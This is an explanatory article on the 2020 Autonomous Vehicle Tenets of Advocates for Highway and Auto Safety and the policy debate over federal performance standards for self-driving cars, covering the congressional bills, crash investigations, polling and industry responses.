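# The Autonomous Vehicle Tenets of Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety and the call for minimum performance standards

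## US car safety law and the self-driving bills of 2017 to 2020

The Autonomous Vehicle Tenets are policy positions on self-driving cars that Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety, a Washington alliance of safety and consumer groups and insurers, published on 30 November 2020 with more than 55 supporting organisations. The groups wanted Congress and the US Department of Transportation (DOT) to write binding federal safety standards for automated vehicles and let states and cities keep regulating how vehicles operate on their streets. At the time, no federal standard tested how well such a vehicle drives. Congress had tried to pass a national self-driving law in 2017 and 2018 and had started drafting another in 2019. Advocates had come to oppose both efforts.

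### Advocates and its method

The heads of several large property and casualty insurers and a few prominent consumer and safety leaders founded Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety in 1989, according to the group's *About Advocates*. Insurers and consumer groups share the board, and the insurers supply the money, according to a release in The Auto Channel (2009). The consumer campaigner Ralph Nader (2023) put the number of paying companies at a dozen or more in *Insurers Can Be Sentinels for Health and Safety*. Insurers pay for crashes, so they have a stake in reducing them. The group's president, Cathy Chase, is a lawyer who joined in 1996.

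The group usually works by persuading Congress to require a piece of safety equipment in every new car. Its model case is the airbag. In a letter to a House subcommittee, Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety (2021) recalled leading the coalition behind the 1991 transport law that made front airbags compulsory, and cited a government estimate that airbags saved 50,457 lives between 1987 and 2017. Campaigns for tyre-pressure monitors, electronic stability control and rear-view cameras followed. Chase (2018), in *Statement of Catherine Chase*, told another subcommittee that the camera rule had taken a decade of work, and that the regulator had not even begun the rule on rear seat belt reminders, which Congress had wanted by October 2015.

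### What federal law covers

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), part of DOT, issues federal motor vehicle safety standards (FMVSS) under the National Traffic and Motor Vehicle Safety Act of 1966. Each standard usually consists of a test and a result that a new vehicle must achieve. Such a standard is a minimum performance standard, meaning that it sets the least a system must do and leaves the design to the manufacturer.

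James Owens, then NHTSA's deputy administrator, described the rest of the scheme in an early 2021 essay. In many countries a government body approves a vehicle type before sale, but in the United States makers certify for themselves that their vehicles meet the standards. The standards cover only a fairly small part of a vehicle, but no part, regulated or not, may pose an unreasonable risk to safety. If NHTSA finds such a risk, it can require the maker to recall and repair the vehicles.

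A maker whose design cannot meet a standard may ask for an exemption. NHTSA can grant one for up to 2,500 vehicles a year for two years if the maker shows that the vehicle is at least as safe as one that complies. In February 2020 it gave the first exemption for a self-driving vehicle to Nuro, a Californian robotics company, covering up to 5,000 small delivery vehicles with no room for people. The FAST Act, a 2015 transport law, also lets automakers test any number of vehicles that do not meet the standards, as long as they do not sell them. Advocates opposed this provision at the time because Congress attached no safety conditions to it.

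By custom, the federal government regulates vehicles and the states regulate their operation, through traffic law, driver licensing and similar measures. Under what lawyers call preemption, a state may not impose its own different standard for any aspect of a vehicle's performance that a federal standard already governs. State rules don't face this conflict where no federal standard exists, which mattered a good deal in the fight over the bills.

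SAE International, an engineering society, sorts driving automation into six levels:

- At Level 0 the human drives, perhaps with warnings or emergency braking.
- At Level 1 the system either steers or controls speed, and at Level 2 it does both, while the human watches the road throughout.
- At Level 3 the system does the whole driving task in certain conditions, and the human must take over on request.
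- At Level 4 it needs no human rescue within its operational design domain, meaning the roads, speeds, weather and other conditions for which its makers designed it.
- At Level 5 it can drive anywhere a person could.

An automated driving system (ADS) is the hardware and software that does the driving at Levels 3 to 5. In the tenets, the term "automated vehicle" (AV) covers Level 2 as well as Levels 3 to 5.

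Advocates complained of a gap in federal law. An ordinary car whose steering wheel, pedals, mirrors and belts meet the FMVSS still meets every standard after sensors and a computer that drives it are added, because none of the standards tests whether the driver, human or computer, notices a cyclist or stops at a red light. States give human drivers a driving test, but federal law has no equivalent for an ADS. Owens confirmed that there were "no regulatory barriers" to deploying an ADS, and that difficulties arose only for unusual designs, such as a vehicle without driver controls.

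He argued that this was not a gap in the law, because the duty to avoid unreasonable risk already applied to an ADS and NHTSA could investigate and recall one like any other equipment. By statute, a new standard must meet a safety need, be practicable and include an objective, repeatable test, and he thought nobody could write such a test for designs that were still changing. As a cautionary example, he wrote that NHTSA had mandated early airbags without knowing enough about them, and that they killed or badly hurt people, particularly women, who sat too close to the wheel.

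The two sides drew opposite lessons from the airbag. Advocates has the stronger case on lives saved, since the mandate has saved tens of thousands despite the early deaths. But Owens had a point about timing, because engineers knew by 1991 what an airbag was supposed to do, while in 2020 there was no agreed measure of good automated driving. The trouble with relying on recalls is that NHTSA has to find an unreasonable risk first, often from crashes. Without a standard, it also has to argue each time about what "unreasonable" means for an automated vehicle.

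### The two bills

The SELF DRIVE Act passed the House of Representatives on a voice vote in September 2017. Its Senate companion, the AV START Act, cleared the Commerce Committee unanimously on 4 October. Both bills covered only vehicles with an ADS, so they left out Level 2 systems such as Tesla's Autopilot. Advocates considered this a serious omission. Three of the fatal crashes on a list that Chase later gave Congress happened with Autopilot in use, and one involved a self-driving test car.

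The House bill would have raised each maker's yearly limit on exempted vehicles from 2,500 to 25,000 at first and 100,000 by the third year. The Senate bill, as amended in committee, would have started at 15,000 and risen to 80,000. Both bills would have stopped states from regulating the design, construction or performance of self-driving vehicles, though the Senate bill did so only for the subjects that makers had to cover in safety reports to DOT. States would have kept control of licensing, registration, insurance and traffic law.

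There was a decent case for displacing state rules. A company cannot sensibly build a different car for each state, and Streetsblog Los Angeles' *Why We Should Be Even More Nervous About AVs* (2020) reported that by February 2020, 29 states allowed AVs on their roads, 12 of them with nobody in the driver's seat. Owens, too, thought a patchwork of state and local evaluations inefficient. But existing law displaces a state rule once there is a federal one, and the objection was that the bills would have displaced state rules on vehicle performance before the federal standards existed. Chase (2020), in *Statement of Catherine Chase*, complained that a later draft with the same approach would "flip the concept of preemption on its head".

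Supporters of quick deployment also argued that it would save lives. The RAND Corporation, a research institute, had estimated that allowing AVs only 10 percent safer than the average human driver would save more people than waiting for near-perfect ones. Chase did not dispute the finding, but she objected to how it was used. The estimate assumes that the vehicles are safer, and neither industry nor regulators had agreed how to tell whether they were, by 10 percent or by a tenth of one percent. She also calculated that Uber's test cars, which had killed one person in about three million miles, had a death rate 28 times worse than the one death per 84.7 million miles on US roads generally. One death is far too few to estimate a rate from, as she more or less conceded, but the comparison works better as she used it, to answer companies that offered their own accumulated miles as proof of safety.

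On 5 March 2018 a coalition that included Advocates, Public Citizen, the American Public Health Association and the Emergency Nurses Association wrote to Senate leaders about AV START. According to Consumer Action's *Stringent safety requirements needed before driverless cars hit the road* (2018), the groups asked for minimum performance standards for the computers that operate AVs, information for consumers about what the cars can and cannot do, and attention to the needs of people with disabilities. Advocates separately criticized a clause, quoted by FleetOwner, that would have let makers disable the steering wheel and pedals while the ADS was driving.

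Opponents noticed this change of tone. In *Cathy Chase's AV START Act Flip-Flop*, the Competitive Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, cited Chase's October 2017 statement welcoming the committee's amendments and saying the bill was also an "AV SAFETY Act". By November 2018 she was asking senators for tighter limits on exemptions and for cybersecurity standards, though she had earlier praised the bill's improvements on both subjects and its text had not changed since. The think tank suspected that safety groups were giving cover to trial lawyers, who wanted to stop AV companies from forcing customers into private arbitration.

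The charge of inconsistency is mostly fair. A group can welcome amendments and still want more, but "AV SAFETY Act" is warm language for a bill it later opposes. The death in Tempe, Arizona, cannot explain the whole shift, because the coalition sent its letter thirteen days earlier. The theory about the lawyers is weaker, because when the tenets appeared with a passage on the right to sue, Advocates added a footnote saying that it took no position on that issue.

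AV START never got a vote on the Senate floor and lapsed when that Congress ended in January 2019. House and Senate committee staff then began circulating sections of a new bill. Chase told a House subcommittee in February 2020 that the six sections circulated so far closely resembled the old bills, and that small nonprofits had to respond to them piecemeal and on short deadlines. Cathy McMorris Rodgers, the senior Republican on the panel, warned at the same hearing that delay could hand the market to China.

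### Tempe and the voluntary system

On 18 March 2018 an Uber test vehicle in self-driving mode struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked a bicycle across a road in Tempe. In November 2019 the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates crashes and makes recommendations but cannot regulate, attributed the immediate cause to the safety operator in the driver's seat, who had been looking at a phone. It also found that Uber lacked a proper safety culture and that there was no federal oversight of AV testing. Chase reported from the investigation that the software misidentified Herzberg three times before the impact. NTSB member Jennifer Homendy said of NHTSA that "they have put technology advancement here before saving lives".

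Advocates has cited the Tempe crash ever since as grounds for federal standards and for a test of what an AV can see. The crash strongly supports the call for such a test. It supports federal standards less clearly, because the Uber was a test vehicle, not for sale, and a standard for cars on sale would not necessarily have covered it. Supervision of testing would have, and Chase did ask for that. She wanted independent review boards, like those that approve medical experiments on people, to clear road tests in advance.

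DOT issued guidance instead of rules. From September 2016 it encouraged developers to publish voluntary safety self-assessments, and three later editions of the guidance kept them voluntary. Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety counted 23 such reports in five years, against roughly 80 companies testing the technology, and likened them to glossy marketing brochures. The two figures are only roughly comparable, because the 23 comes from a NHTSA web page as it stood in August 2020, about four years after the start, and the 80 comes from a 2019 Brookings Institution article. Even so, no plausible correction would show that most developers had published a report. DOT had also never set standard requirements for what a report should contain.

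Voluntary promises had a mixed record elsewhere. In 2016 twenty automakers pledged to fit automatic emergency braking (AEB), which brakes when a collision is imminent, to nearly all new cars by 2023. Owens pointed to ten automakers that already had it on every passenger vehicle in 2020. Advocates noted that General Motors had it on 46 percent of its vehicles and Fiat Chrysler on 13.5 percent, and that a company could drop out without penalty.

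In November 2020 NHTSA took a first step towards rules on how an ADS drives, by asking for comments on a possible "framework" of safety principles that might combine guidance with eventual regulation. In February of that year, Chase had told Congress that a "framework" sounds promising but does not require anyone to do anything.

### What the polls found

Advocates also claimed public support. In January 2020 it commissioned the polling firm ENGINE to survey more than 2,000 adults. According to ITS Digest's *Survey Says* (2020), 85 percent were concerned about sharing the road with a driverless car, 71 percent supported minimum safety requirements, and 76 percent thought a driverless car should have to pass a "vision test". Sixty-three percent were concerned about letting each company sell up to 100,000 vehicles that did not meet existing standards, the figure in the old House bill.

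The coalition most often quoted a result about minimum performance standards. According to the Teamsters (2020), a transport workers' union, almost seven in ten people in the poll would be "more comfortable" with AVs if makers had to meet such standards before selling them. ITS Digest gave the number as 68 percent and wrote that these requirements would address people's worries. Streetsblog Los Angeles reported that the same 68 percent believed better standards would make AVs safe enough for the streets, which is a different and much stronger opinion than feeling more comfortable.

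Advocates, which campaigns for standards, paid for this poll, and the reported questions offer a safeguard without mentioning any cost or delay, which most people would accept. Other polling also found unease about the technology. In 2019 the American Automobile Association found that 71 percent of US drivers would be afraid to ride in a fully self-driving vehicle. Smart Cities Dive reported that when Advocates repeated its survey in 2023, 64 percent said that minimum government requirements could ease their concerns, and 72 percent wanted the vision test.

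## What the tenets of November 2020 ask for

The tenets fill eight pages and have four parts, which cover the safety of road users, accessibility, the rights of consumers and workers, and local control of transport. The safety part takes up more than half of the text and contains all the proposed vehicle standards. According to the Teamsters, Chase urged Congress and DOT at the launch to use the document as their "GPS" to "guarantee public safety".

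### Scope and signatories

The tenets apply to vehicles at SAE Levels 2 to 5 with a gross vehicle weight rating (the most a vehicle may weigh when loaded) of 10,000 pounds or less. These include cars, vans and most pickup trucks. A footnote says that commercial vehicles and delivery robots, even those on sidewalks, also need comprehensive rules, including on having a licensed driver behind the wheel. Chase told a House subcommittee in February 2022 that automated trucks needed safeguards beyond the tenets, and testified three years later that many of the same principles could apply to such trucks.

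The coalition included Level 2, which the 2017 bills had left out. The reason is easy to see in *Crashes and Failures Involving Vehicles Equipped with Autonomous Driving Systems*, a list that Advocates gave a House subcommittee with the tenets in May 2021. Twelve of the fourteen entries involve Teslas, and in six of those the car hit a police or fire vehicle. The list slightly overstates the case, since for three of the twelve it gives no finding that Autopilot was on.

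By 2 December 2020 the tenets had 60 supporters, including Advocates itself and one individual, Joan Claybrook, a former head of NHTSA. About a third were cycling and walking groups, many of them local, such as Bike Pittsburgh and Wyoming Pathways. The Teamsters, the Transport Workers Union and the AFL-CIO's Transportation Trades Department signed for organised labour, and the American Association for Justice for trial lawyers. Three disability organisations signed, but none specifically represents blind people, who stand to gain a good deal from self-driving cars. The rest included Consumer Reports, the National Association of City Transportation Officials, trauma and brain injury groups, and organisations of emergency nurses, federal law enforcement officers and families of crash victims. No carmaker, AV developer or insurance company signed in its own name.

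A coalition this broad can reach many members of Congress, but it is hard to satisfy. Sam Loesche of the Teamsters said at the launch that lawmakers should scrap any package that ignored one group's priorities. By that test, they should scrap even a bill with excellent safety standards if it had nothing on retraining. According to a note at the end of the tenets, the signatories may also have other priorities.

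### The safety standards

The coalition wanted Congress to order DOT to start writing standards and to finish them by a "prompt date certain", but the tenets do not specify a date.

The tenets begin with the existing FMVSS. They would let NHTSA revise or repeal a standard to make room for AVs only through public rulemaking, not by an internal decision, and any revised standard would have to meet the same safety need. NHTSA could still rewrite a standard that assumes a steering wheel, as long as the new version protected people as well as the old one. The tenets set no limit on exemptions, though at the launch Chase disputed that the industry needed tens of thousands of them.

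The signatories also want every new vehicle, automated or not, to have lane departure warning, blind spot warning, and AEB that detects pedestrians and cyclists, with a minimum performance requirement for each. They argue that AVs build on these systems, and that some of the systems have malfunctioned dangerously because no standard governs them.

For any vehicle that may need a human to take over, the tenets require alerts that catch the driver's attention early enough. Someone who is texting or asleep must first notice the alert, then understand the situation, then take control, and each step takes time. The reasoning is sound, but the remedy is limited. The tenets never mention monitoring the driver, such as with a camera that checks whether the driver is watching the road. One driver on Advocates' crash list was, according to police, watching a film on his phone when his Tesla ran into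 a police car in North Carolina. An alert also helps only if the system detects a problem, and a Level 2 system that has failed to detect a parked police car will not sound one for it.

The rule on the operational design domain (ODD) would require manufacturers to build in safeguards that keep a driving system within the conditions it can handle. Those conditions include road type, area, speed, weather, time of day and any road markings or signals the vehicle depends on. The tenets also treat the ability to obey local law as part of the ODD. On this reading, a car that could not follow a city's traffic rules would be outside its ODD in that city, and a federal standard would keep it from driving itself there.

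The "safe fallback" rule would require every driving automation system to detect when it has failed or left its operational design domain, and then move to a condition that lowers the risk of a crash or injury. SAE's term "driving automation system" includes driver assistance, so the rule would be demanding for Level 2 products, which rely on the human as the fallback.

The sentence in the same rule most likely to alarm a robotaxi company calls it essential that people in a driverless car can "assume manual control to complete or command a safe transition" to a safe place and get out. The word "command" allows for a button or a spoken instruction that makes the car pull over. The next sentence supports this reading, because it requires that all occupants be able to use the mechanism, including people with disabilities, and a blind passenger could press a button but not steer to the roadside.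 The drafting is still poor, because "manual control" is an odd name for a stop button, and a hostile reader can fairly quote the first half as a demand for a steering wheel and pedals in every vehicle.

Several demands deal with the electronics underneath:

- DOT and the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a federal measurement agency, would develop a cybersecurity standard for automated driving systems, which DOT would then apply to all new vehicles.
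- Electronics and software that run safety or driving systems would have to meet minimum requirements, both as separate components and working together.
- Under a functional safety standard, the maker would demonstrate to NHTSA that the vehicle performs reliably in the conditions it was designed for. NHTSA would check the maker's certification, running its own tests as needed.
- Makers would need procedures for what an AV does after a crash, including how it shuts down, to protect occupants, other road users and rescuers.
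- For over-the-air updates, meaning software that a maker sends to cars wirelessly, NHTSA would limit when makers may use them and say which ones require a recall or new proof of safety. Owners would get an explanation of each update, and could neither refuse nor be charged for one that improves safety.

The functional safety rule would change self-certification more than the other proposed rules. The maker would still certify the vehicle, but it would have to prove the vehicle's functional safety to NHTSA, which would be required to verify it. The tenets do not specify whether this must happen before sale. If so, the US system would be close to the government approval that many other countries use. The cybersecurity passage also leans toward government approval, as it favourably mentions how the Federal Aviation Administration certifies airliners.

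### The vision test

Chase had asked for a "vision test" while the Senate was considering AV START, and the tenets describe it more fully. The test must guarantee that an AV will operate "on all roads and in all weather conditions" and will properly detect and respond to other vehicles and to all people and objects around it. The tenets specifically name Black and Brown people, pedestrians, cyclists, wheelchair users and people with other assistive technology, children and strollers, motorcycles, road infrastructure, construction zones, roadside workers, and encounters with police and first responders. Smart Cities Dive, reporting on the launch, linked the test to the technology's failures to recognise some pedestrians, including people with darker skin.

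The proposal is broader than its name suggests. Unlike an eye test for drivers, it also covers how the vehicle responds to what it detects. A car that correctly identified a wheelchair user but drove on would fail.

The passage is less clear about which vehicles must take the test. It opens with "driverless cars" and then switches to "an AV", a term that elsewhere in the document includes Level 2. Most of the detection failures on Advocates' crash list involved Teslas with a human in the driver's seat, which a test for only driverless cars would not cover.

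Under the tenets, any algorithm that informs the technology "must be free of bias", and the developer must show that its training data, the examples from which the software learns, represent everyone who uses the roads. Algorithms should be transparent to users, testable for errors and bias without revealing trade secrets, and designed for fairness and accuracy. Their data should avoid "proxies", and decisions with significant consequences for consumers should be explainable. DOT would review the algorithms and the developer's risk assessments, then verify that the developer had corrected any problems. NHTSA's civil rights director would lead the work with the agency's researchers and lawyers, though the tenets acknowledge that the director's office would need more money, expertise and authority.

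It makes good sense to test for unequal detection and to ask about training data. Some of the other principles seem to come from debates about lending or hiring, where a postcode can stand in for race. It is hard to say what would count as a forbidden proxy in software that detects pedestrians in camera images. These principles also regulate how a company develops its product, which a minimum performance standard does not. If a car reliably stops for everyone, a regulator could reasonably accept an algorithm that nobody can fully explain.

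The phrase about all roads and all weather is a bigger problem because it contradicts the ODD rule. If a vehicle's ODD may be limited to dry city streets below 40 miles an hour, the vehicle cannot also be required to drive on an icy mountain road. Taken literally, the vision test would allow only Level 5 vehicles. It would rule out every Level 4 vehicle because all of them are confined to an ODD, as Jeff Farrah, head of the Autonomous Vehicle Industry Association, told the U.S. House of Representatives (2025).

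The coalition probably meant that a vehicle must detect everyone and everything it could meet wherever its maker lets it drive, though the 2020 wording does not make this clear. Its long and careful rule about ODDs would be pointless if no vehicle could have one. Advocates has also since campaigned for limits on where AVs drive. A poll it commissioned in March 2026 asked whether makers should disclose the conditions in which their vehicles can operate safely and keep them within those conditions, and Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety (2026) reported 74 percent support.

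The tenets also give no pass mark. They do not specify how far away a car must detect a child, at what speed it must stop, how many misses it may have in a thousand trials, or how large a gap in detection between people with light and dark skin would count as bias. The other standards contain no numbers either. For example, they do not define how much time is "sufficient" for a driver to take over.

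The coalition had some reason not to set figures. The tenets are instructions for Congress, which normally tells NHTSA what a rule must achieve and leaves the figures to the agency's engineers, and a coalition of cyclists, nurses and unions had little authority to pick a stopping distance. But where the tenets describe a result, they use absolute words such as "guarantee", "all people and objects" and "free of bias". No finite set of trials can prove any of these, so NHTSA would have to choose a tolerable rate of failure. The tenets don't help the agency make that choice, which would decide whether the vision test was a formality or kept every AV off the market.

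### Data, road tests and enforcement

The coalition wanted to replace the voluntary safety reports with mandatory, public ones. Each maker would describe what its system can do, its operational design domain (ODD) and other limits, how and when it alerts the driver, and what data it records. NHTSA would review every submission and could demand more information. Makers could not substitute simulated miles for miles on the road, and a false statement could bring civil or criminal penalties. The tenets also say that these submissions must not replace standards, which is a reasonable precaution after four years of voluntary guidance.

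A new FMVSS would require all vehicles to record the data needed to judge how safely AVs perform. The signatories also wanted data on near misses and on disengagements, when the automation stops driving and a human takes over, so that cities could find dangerous junctions. Cities would use real-time figures on speed, travel time and traffic volume to manage congestion. The data would go to federal, state and local agencies, researchers, police, first responders, vehicle operators, insurers and the public, with "appropriate privacy protections".

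Privacy matters here because real-time records of vehicles can show where people go. Under the privacy tenet, companies may collect or share personal information only to deliver a service the customer has asked for or opted into. The tenet allows exceptions for safety, essential public purposes, data security, legal compliance and "analytics/performance monitoring, among other purposes". Those exceptions could cover most of what a manufacturer already does with personal information. A company would still need customers' express permission to sell their data, and customers could see and delete any data it did not need for the permitted purposes.

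For tests on public roads, the tenets adopt Chase's idea of independent review boards, which would be governed by an adapted version of the federal rules on medical research. Those rules would need considerable changes because they rely heavily on informed consent, and a pedestrian crossing the street has not agreed to take part in a test. But medical boards also weigh risks before an experiment starts, and that practice would suit road tests well.

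Under the tenets, NHTSA would collect reports of crashes in testing, set common measures of safety so that the public could compare developers, and decide which events must halt a test until a review is complete. Test vehicles could not carry passengers or goods for pay. This would have stopped robotaxi companies from charging for rides while still refining their systems, a common practice, unless they no longer called the vehicles test vehicles.

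The tenets would give NHTSA much more work, and without more engineers it could not carry out most of the reviews they assign to it. The coalition therefore asked for more staff and money, larger civil fines, wider use of criminal penalties and "imminent hazard authority", a power to act at once against a serious danger. Jack Gillis of the Consumer Federation of America said at the launch that denying the agency these resources would be "regulatory malfeasance".

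### Access, consumers and workers

According to the tenets, more than 57 million Americans, nearly one in five, have disabilities, and many of them cannot get a driving licence or afford an adapted vehicle. The tenets ask Congress to require controls and displays that disabled people can use, along with ramps and a way to secure wheelchairs. A letter from disability groups, which the signatory Disability Rights Education and Defense Fund (DREDF) posted in 2026, is more specific. It says that passengers must be able to remain in their wheelchairs, that people with sensory or cognitive disabilities must be able to operate the interface, and that the vehicle must detect pedestrians with any kind of disability.

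The tenets would bar licensing authorities from discriminating on grounds of disability at Levels 4 and 5. Without such a rule, a state might require somebody in a driverless car to hold an ordinary licence, which would exclude many of the people who need the car most. AV services would also have to consider ways to pay other than a card or an app for households with no bank account or limited banking services, which the coalition puts at a quarter of US households. This requirement is weak, because a company could comply by considering cash and rejecting it.

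Buyers would get information about an AV at the point of sale, in the manual and with every update. NHTSA would also run a website where anyone could enter a vehicle identification number and find that vehicle's level of automation, its limits and any exemption from safety standards. This is among the most practical ideas in the document, because a used-car buyer cannot easily tell what an earlier software update added or removed, and NHTSA already runs a public website on car safety. The coalition also wanted the government's crash ratings to cover how vehicles perform in crashes with pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists.

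The unions obtained strong wording on jobs: existing and foreseeable problems for workers must be dealt with "before this technology is broadly deployed on our roads". None of the safety standards sets such an explicit condition on deployment. Congress would have to fund retraining and protect workers in federal contracts. Companies and public agencies planning to switch to AV fleets would have to be honest with their staff about budgets and timing, and negotiate these matters where there is a union. Employees and contractors could report safety defects to NHTSA regardless of any non-disclosure agreements.

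The tenet headed "Consumer and Worker Rights" would preserve the right to sue over injuries from AVs and stop companies from making customers sign it away. It would also bar the use of "exploitative" contractor arrangements to escape liability or deny workers their rights. One clause begins "Nothing in this bill", though the tenets are not a bill, so it probably came from proposed legislation. This is the tenet on which Advocates takes no position. The footnote gives no reason, but the insurers on Advocates' board, who often pay the damages, and the consumer groups, who want access to the courts, would have trouble agreeing on a position.

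### States and cities

The fourth part keeps the usual split between federal rules on performance and state rules on operation. Under it, no new AV law could stop states and localities from regulating operation, including for noise, air quality and congestion. The coalition also asked DOT for a broad study of AVs' effects on traffic, pollution, land use, public transport and jobs. Scott Goldstein of Transportation for America, another signatory, worried that AVs would encourage longer trips and more spread-out development.

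Performance and operation are hard to separate once software does the driving. A rule that keeps AVs off certain streets in heavy snow restricts their operation, but it also restricts the ODD, which the tenets assign to NHTSA. When Chase appeared before the U.S. House of Representatives in June 2025, she cited state limits on where, when and in what weather AVs can operate as an example of regulation worth protecting. NHTSA could set a floor and states could add restrictions, but the tenets don't describe this arrangement.

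The tenets also contain a smaller inconsistency over licensing. The coalition wanted states to keep their traditional powers, but it also wanted Congress to ban disability discrimination in licensing, which states control. Most of the signatories would doubtless defend the ban as a civil rights rule, and it is a good one, but it shows that they accepted federal limits on the states when they liked the result.

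### Later versions and the "driving test"

Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety has not announced a new edition of the tenets. In late November 2026 its home page still promoted them under their 2020 title, *A "GPS" to Guarantee Public Safety*. Support had grown to more than 65 organisations by April 2026. In her February 2025 testimony, Chase called the second part "guaranteeing accessibility and equity". The original heading was "Guaranteeing Accessibility for All", so the wording may have been lightly edited, or she may have just been paraphrasing.

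In the tenets, Advocates asks for a vision test, not a "driving test", and it kept to that wording in April 2026. Chase came closest to the idea of a driving test in December 2022, when, according to Streetsblog California (2022), she compared the vision test to the one human drivers take at a motor vehicle office, and the crash procedures to what people learn in driver's education.

Others did propose a driving test. In October 2024, Henry Liu, who leads the University of Michigan's centre for testing autonomous vehicles, called for a national driver's test (Fortune, 2024). In 2025, Farrah asked Congress for a NHTSA rule requiring each manufacturer to certify that its vehicles pass "behavioral competency tests". Consumer Reports, a signatory of the tenets, came closer to this position in February 2026, when it argued in its *Letter to Senate Commerce Committee* that a system taking over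 from a human driver must at least meet the standards of safe driving expected of a human.

The tenets cover parts of a driving test under other headings, since a vehicle would have to respond properly to what it detects and obey local traffic law. But they do not call for a single test of whether it drives competently. Liu's proposal also avoids the contradiction over roads and weather, because he would test each vehicle in the traffic situations where its manufacturer wants to use it.

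## 2021 to 2024: first uses, and what a measurable standard looks like

Advocates got its first chance to use the tenets in Congress within months. In spring 2021, Senators John Thune and Gary Peters drafted an amendment to add self-driving provisions to the Endless Frontier Act, a bill on research and competition with China. The amendment would have raised each maker's limit on exempted vehicles to the level proposed in the old AV START Act. In April, Chase sent the surface transport subcommittee, which Peters chaired, a statement with the tenets attached. She opposed any increase in the limit and any ban on state safety rules where no federal rule existed.

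Chase argued that companies did not need more exemptions, since General Motors had launched self-driving cars in San Francisco in December 2020 and Ford was putting seven billion dollars into the technology. But makers need exemptions mainly to sell vehicles without steering wheels or mirrors, and for those the limit on exemptions was probably a smaller obstacle than NHTSA's slow decisions, which a higher limit would not have sped up. In *A Regulatory Framework for Autonomous Vehicle Deployment and Safety* (2021), Kevin Vincent, a former chief counsel of the agency, reported that Nuro waited more than 15 months for its exemption. General Motors announced that it would withdraw its request while NHTSA was still considering it.

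The amendment never got into the bill. In a letter to a House subcommittee that May, Advocates went further than the tenets by asking for driver monitoring technology in new vehicles, with a minimum performance standard. Monitoring would help with drivers who sleep or text, while the tenets called only for alerting them. At the subcommittee's hearing the next day, according to the Eno Center for Transportation's *Congressional Hearing Discusses Promises and Perils of Automated Vehicles*, members agreed that AVs could make roads safer, but questions about racial bias, cybersecurity and liability remained open.

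The infrastructure law of November 2021 gave the coalition two things it wanted: an order to DOT to require AEB on passenger vehicles, and a report on how AVs would affect safety, mobility and the environment. It did not change the exemption limit. House leaders tried again in 2023 to pass a self-driving bill, but Congress did not pass one. Transport Topics' *House Transportation Leaders Tout Self-Driving Technology* described a hearing that July ahead of the new bill, and in September Chase urged a different House committee to reject "mass exemptions".

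### Driverless trucks

Chase testified to the House subcommittee on highways on 2 February 2022 and again on 13 September 2023, both times making demands about trucks that the tenets had left for later. *The Road Ahead for Automated Vehicles* (House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, 2022), the record of the first hearing, records that she wanted every automated truck to carry a driver with a commercial licence "for the foreseeable future", whatever its level of automation. The driver would need extra training, including a minimum number of hours at the wheel. If a defect affected a whole fleet, every truck in it would have to stop until the company fixed it.

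The fleet rule makes sense, because trucks that run the same software can all make the same mistake. The driver rule is harder to reconcile with a minimum performance standard. Under Chase's proposal, a truck that passed every federal test would still need a driver in the cab, which would remove much of the economic reason for building it. Chase fairly pointed out that no such tests existed and that an 80,000-pound truck does far more damage than a car, but these are reasons to require a driver until good tests exist. She did not say what standard a truck would have to meet before it could operate without one.

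Chris Spear of the American Trucking Associations spoke for the industry at the second hearing, the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Future of Automated Commercial Motor Vehicles* (2023). He put the shortage of drivers at 78,000 and asked for federal rules that would override state rules on vehicle design. He also asked for "performance-based standards" with objective tests, a kind of federal rule similar to what Chase wanted, but the two disagreed about what should happen until one existed. Chase pointed to San Francisco, where the fire department had counted 39 robotaxi incidents since January 2023.

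### The framework notice and the carmakers' reply

Three days after the coalition published the tenets, NHTSA's *Framework for Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) asked the public how to "objectively define, assess, and manage" the safety of an ADS. The agency divided the system's work into sensing (collecting data from cameras and other instruments), perception (working out what is there), planning (deciding what to do) and control (steering, braking and accelerating). The law firm Hogan Lovells' summary, *NHTSA proposed framework for automated driving system safety* (2020), said the notice departed from earlier ones because NHTSA was considering a framework tailored to ADS.

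The Transportation Trades Department, which signed the tenets, wrote *Trump Administration ADS Framework is a Nonstarter*. By contrast, the free-market Reason Foundation's *Comments on the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration Framework* opposed writing special government standards for AVs "at this time". The carmakers' trade group, the Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2021), sent a long reply on 1 April 2021. Its members make nearly 99 percent of the cars and light trucks sold in the United States.

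They argued that it was too soon for a rule. NHTSA could not show the safety need that the law requires without data from mature AVs on the road, and it could not check that a test measured the right thing without vehicles to try it on. A premature rule might measure the wrong aspect of driving or lock in one technology. In the meantime, the Alliance wanted voluntary safety reports, clearer guidance on exemptions, and a national pilot programme in which companies would share data with NHTSA in return for another route to deployment.

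If standards did come, the Alliance wanted NHTSA to test whole vehicles rather than their parts. To drive a set test route, for example, a car has to sense its surroundings, recognise other road users and plan around them, so a test of the car's control indirectly tests these abilities too. NHTSA also would not have to rewrite the rule whenever a company changed its sensors. This is a good argument provided the test is hard enough, since a car can complete an easy route without detecting a pedestrian who happens to step out of its way.

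A worse problem with the argument about timing is that the public would share the road with large numbers of AVs before any standard applied, since the Alliance thought it "very difficult, if not impossible" to develop standards before AVs were widely available. At the 2022 hearing, Chase answered that if companies could figure out how to build AVs, DOT could figure out how to write standards for them. But knowing how to build an AV is not enough to decide what level of performance a standard should require. A better answer is the Alliance's own point that a new standard takes many years, which is a strong reason to begin the research early.

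Vincent suggested a compromise in which NHTSA would adopt performance standards for driving decisions, based on work by engineering bodies. It would also set standards for how companies design and test their systems and require them to correct faults promptly. One candidate was IEEE P2846, a draft standard on what an AV should assume about the movements of other road users. Intel supported Vincent's paper and was also leading the work on that draft, so it had a stake in which standards NHTSA adopted.

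### Crash reports and AV STEP

NHTSA began in June 2021 with Standing General Order 2021-01, which required makers and operators to report crashes in which an ADS or a Level 2 system had been running within 30 seconds of the impact. In 2022 Chase described the order as limited to serious crashes, while Farrah (2024), in *Testimony of Jeff Farrah*, told senators that it covered every incident "no matter how minor". Each described part of the order. As first issued, it required quick reports of crashes that involved a death, hospital treatment, an airbag, a tow truck or a vulnerable road user such as a pedestrian. Companies with an ADS also had to report less serious crashes every month.

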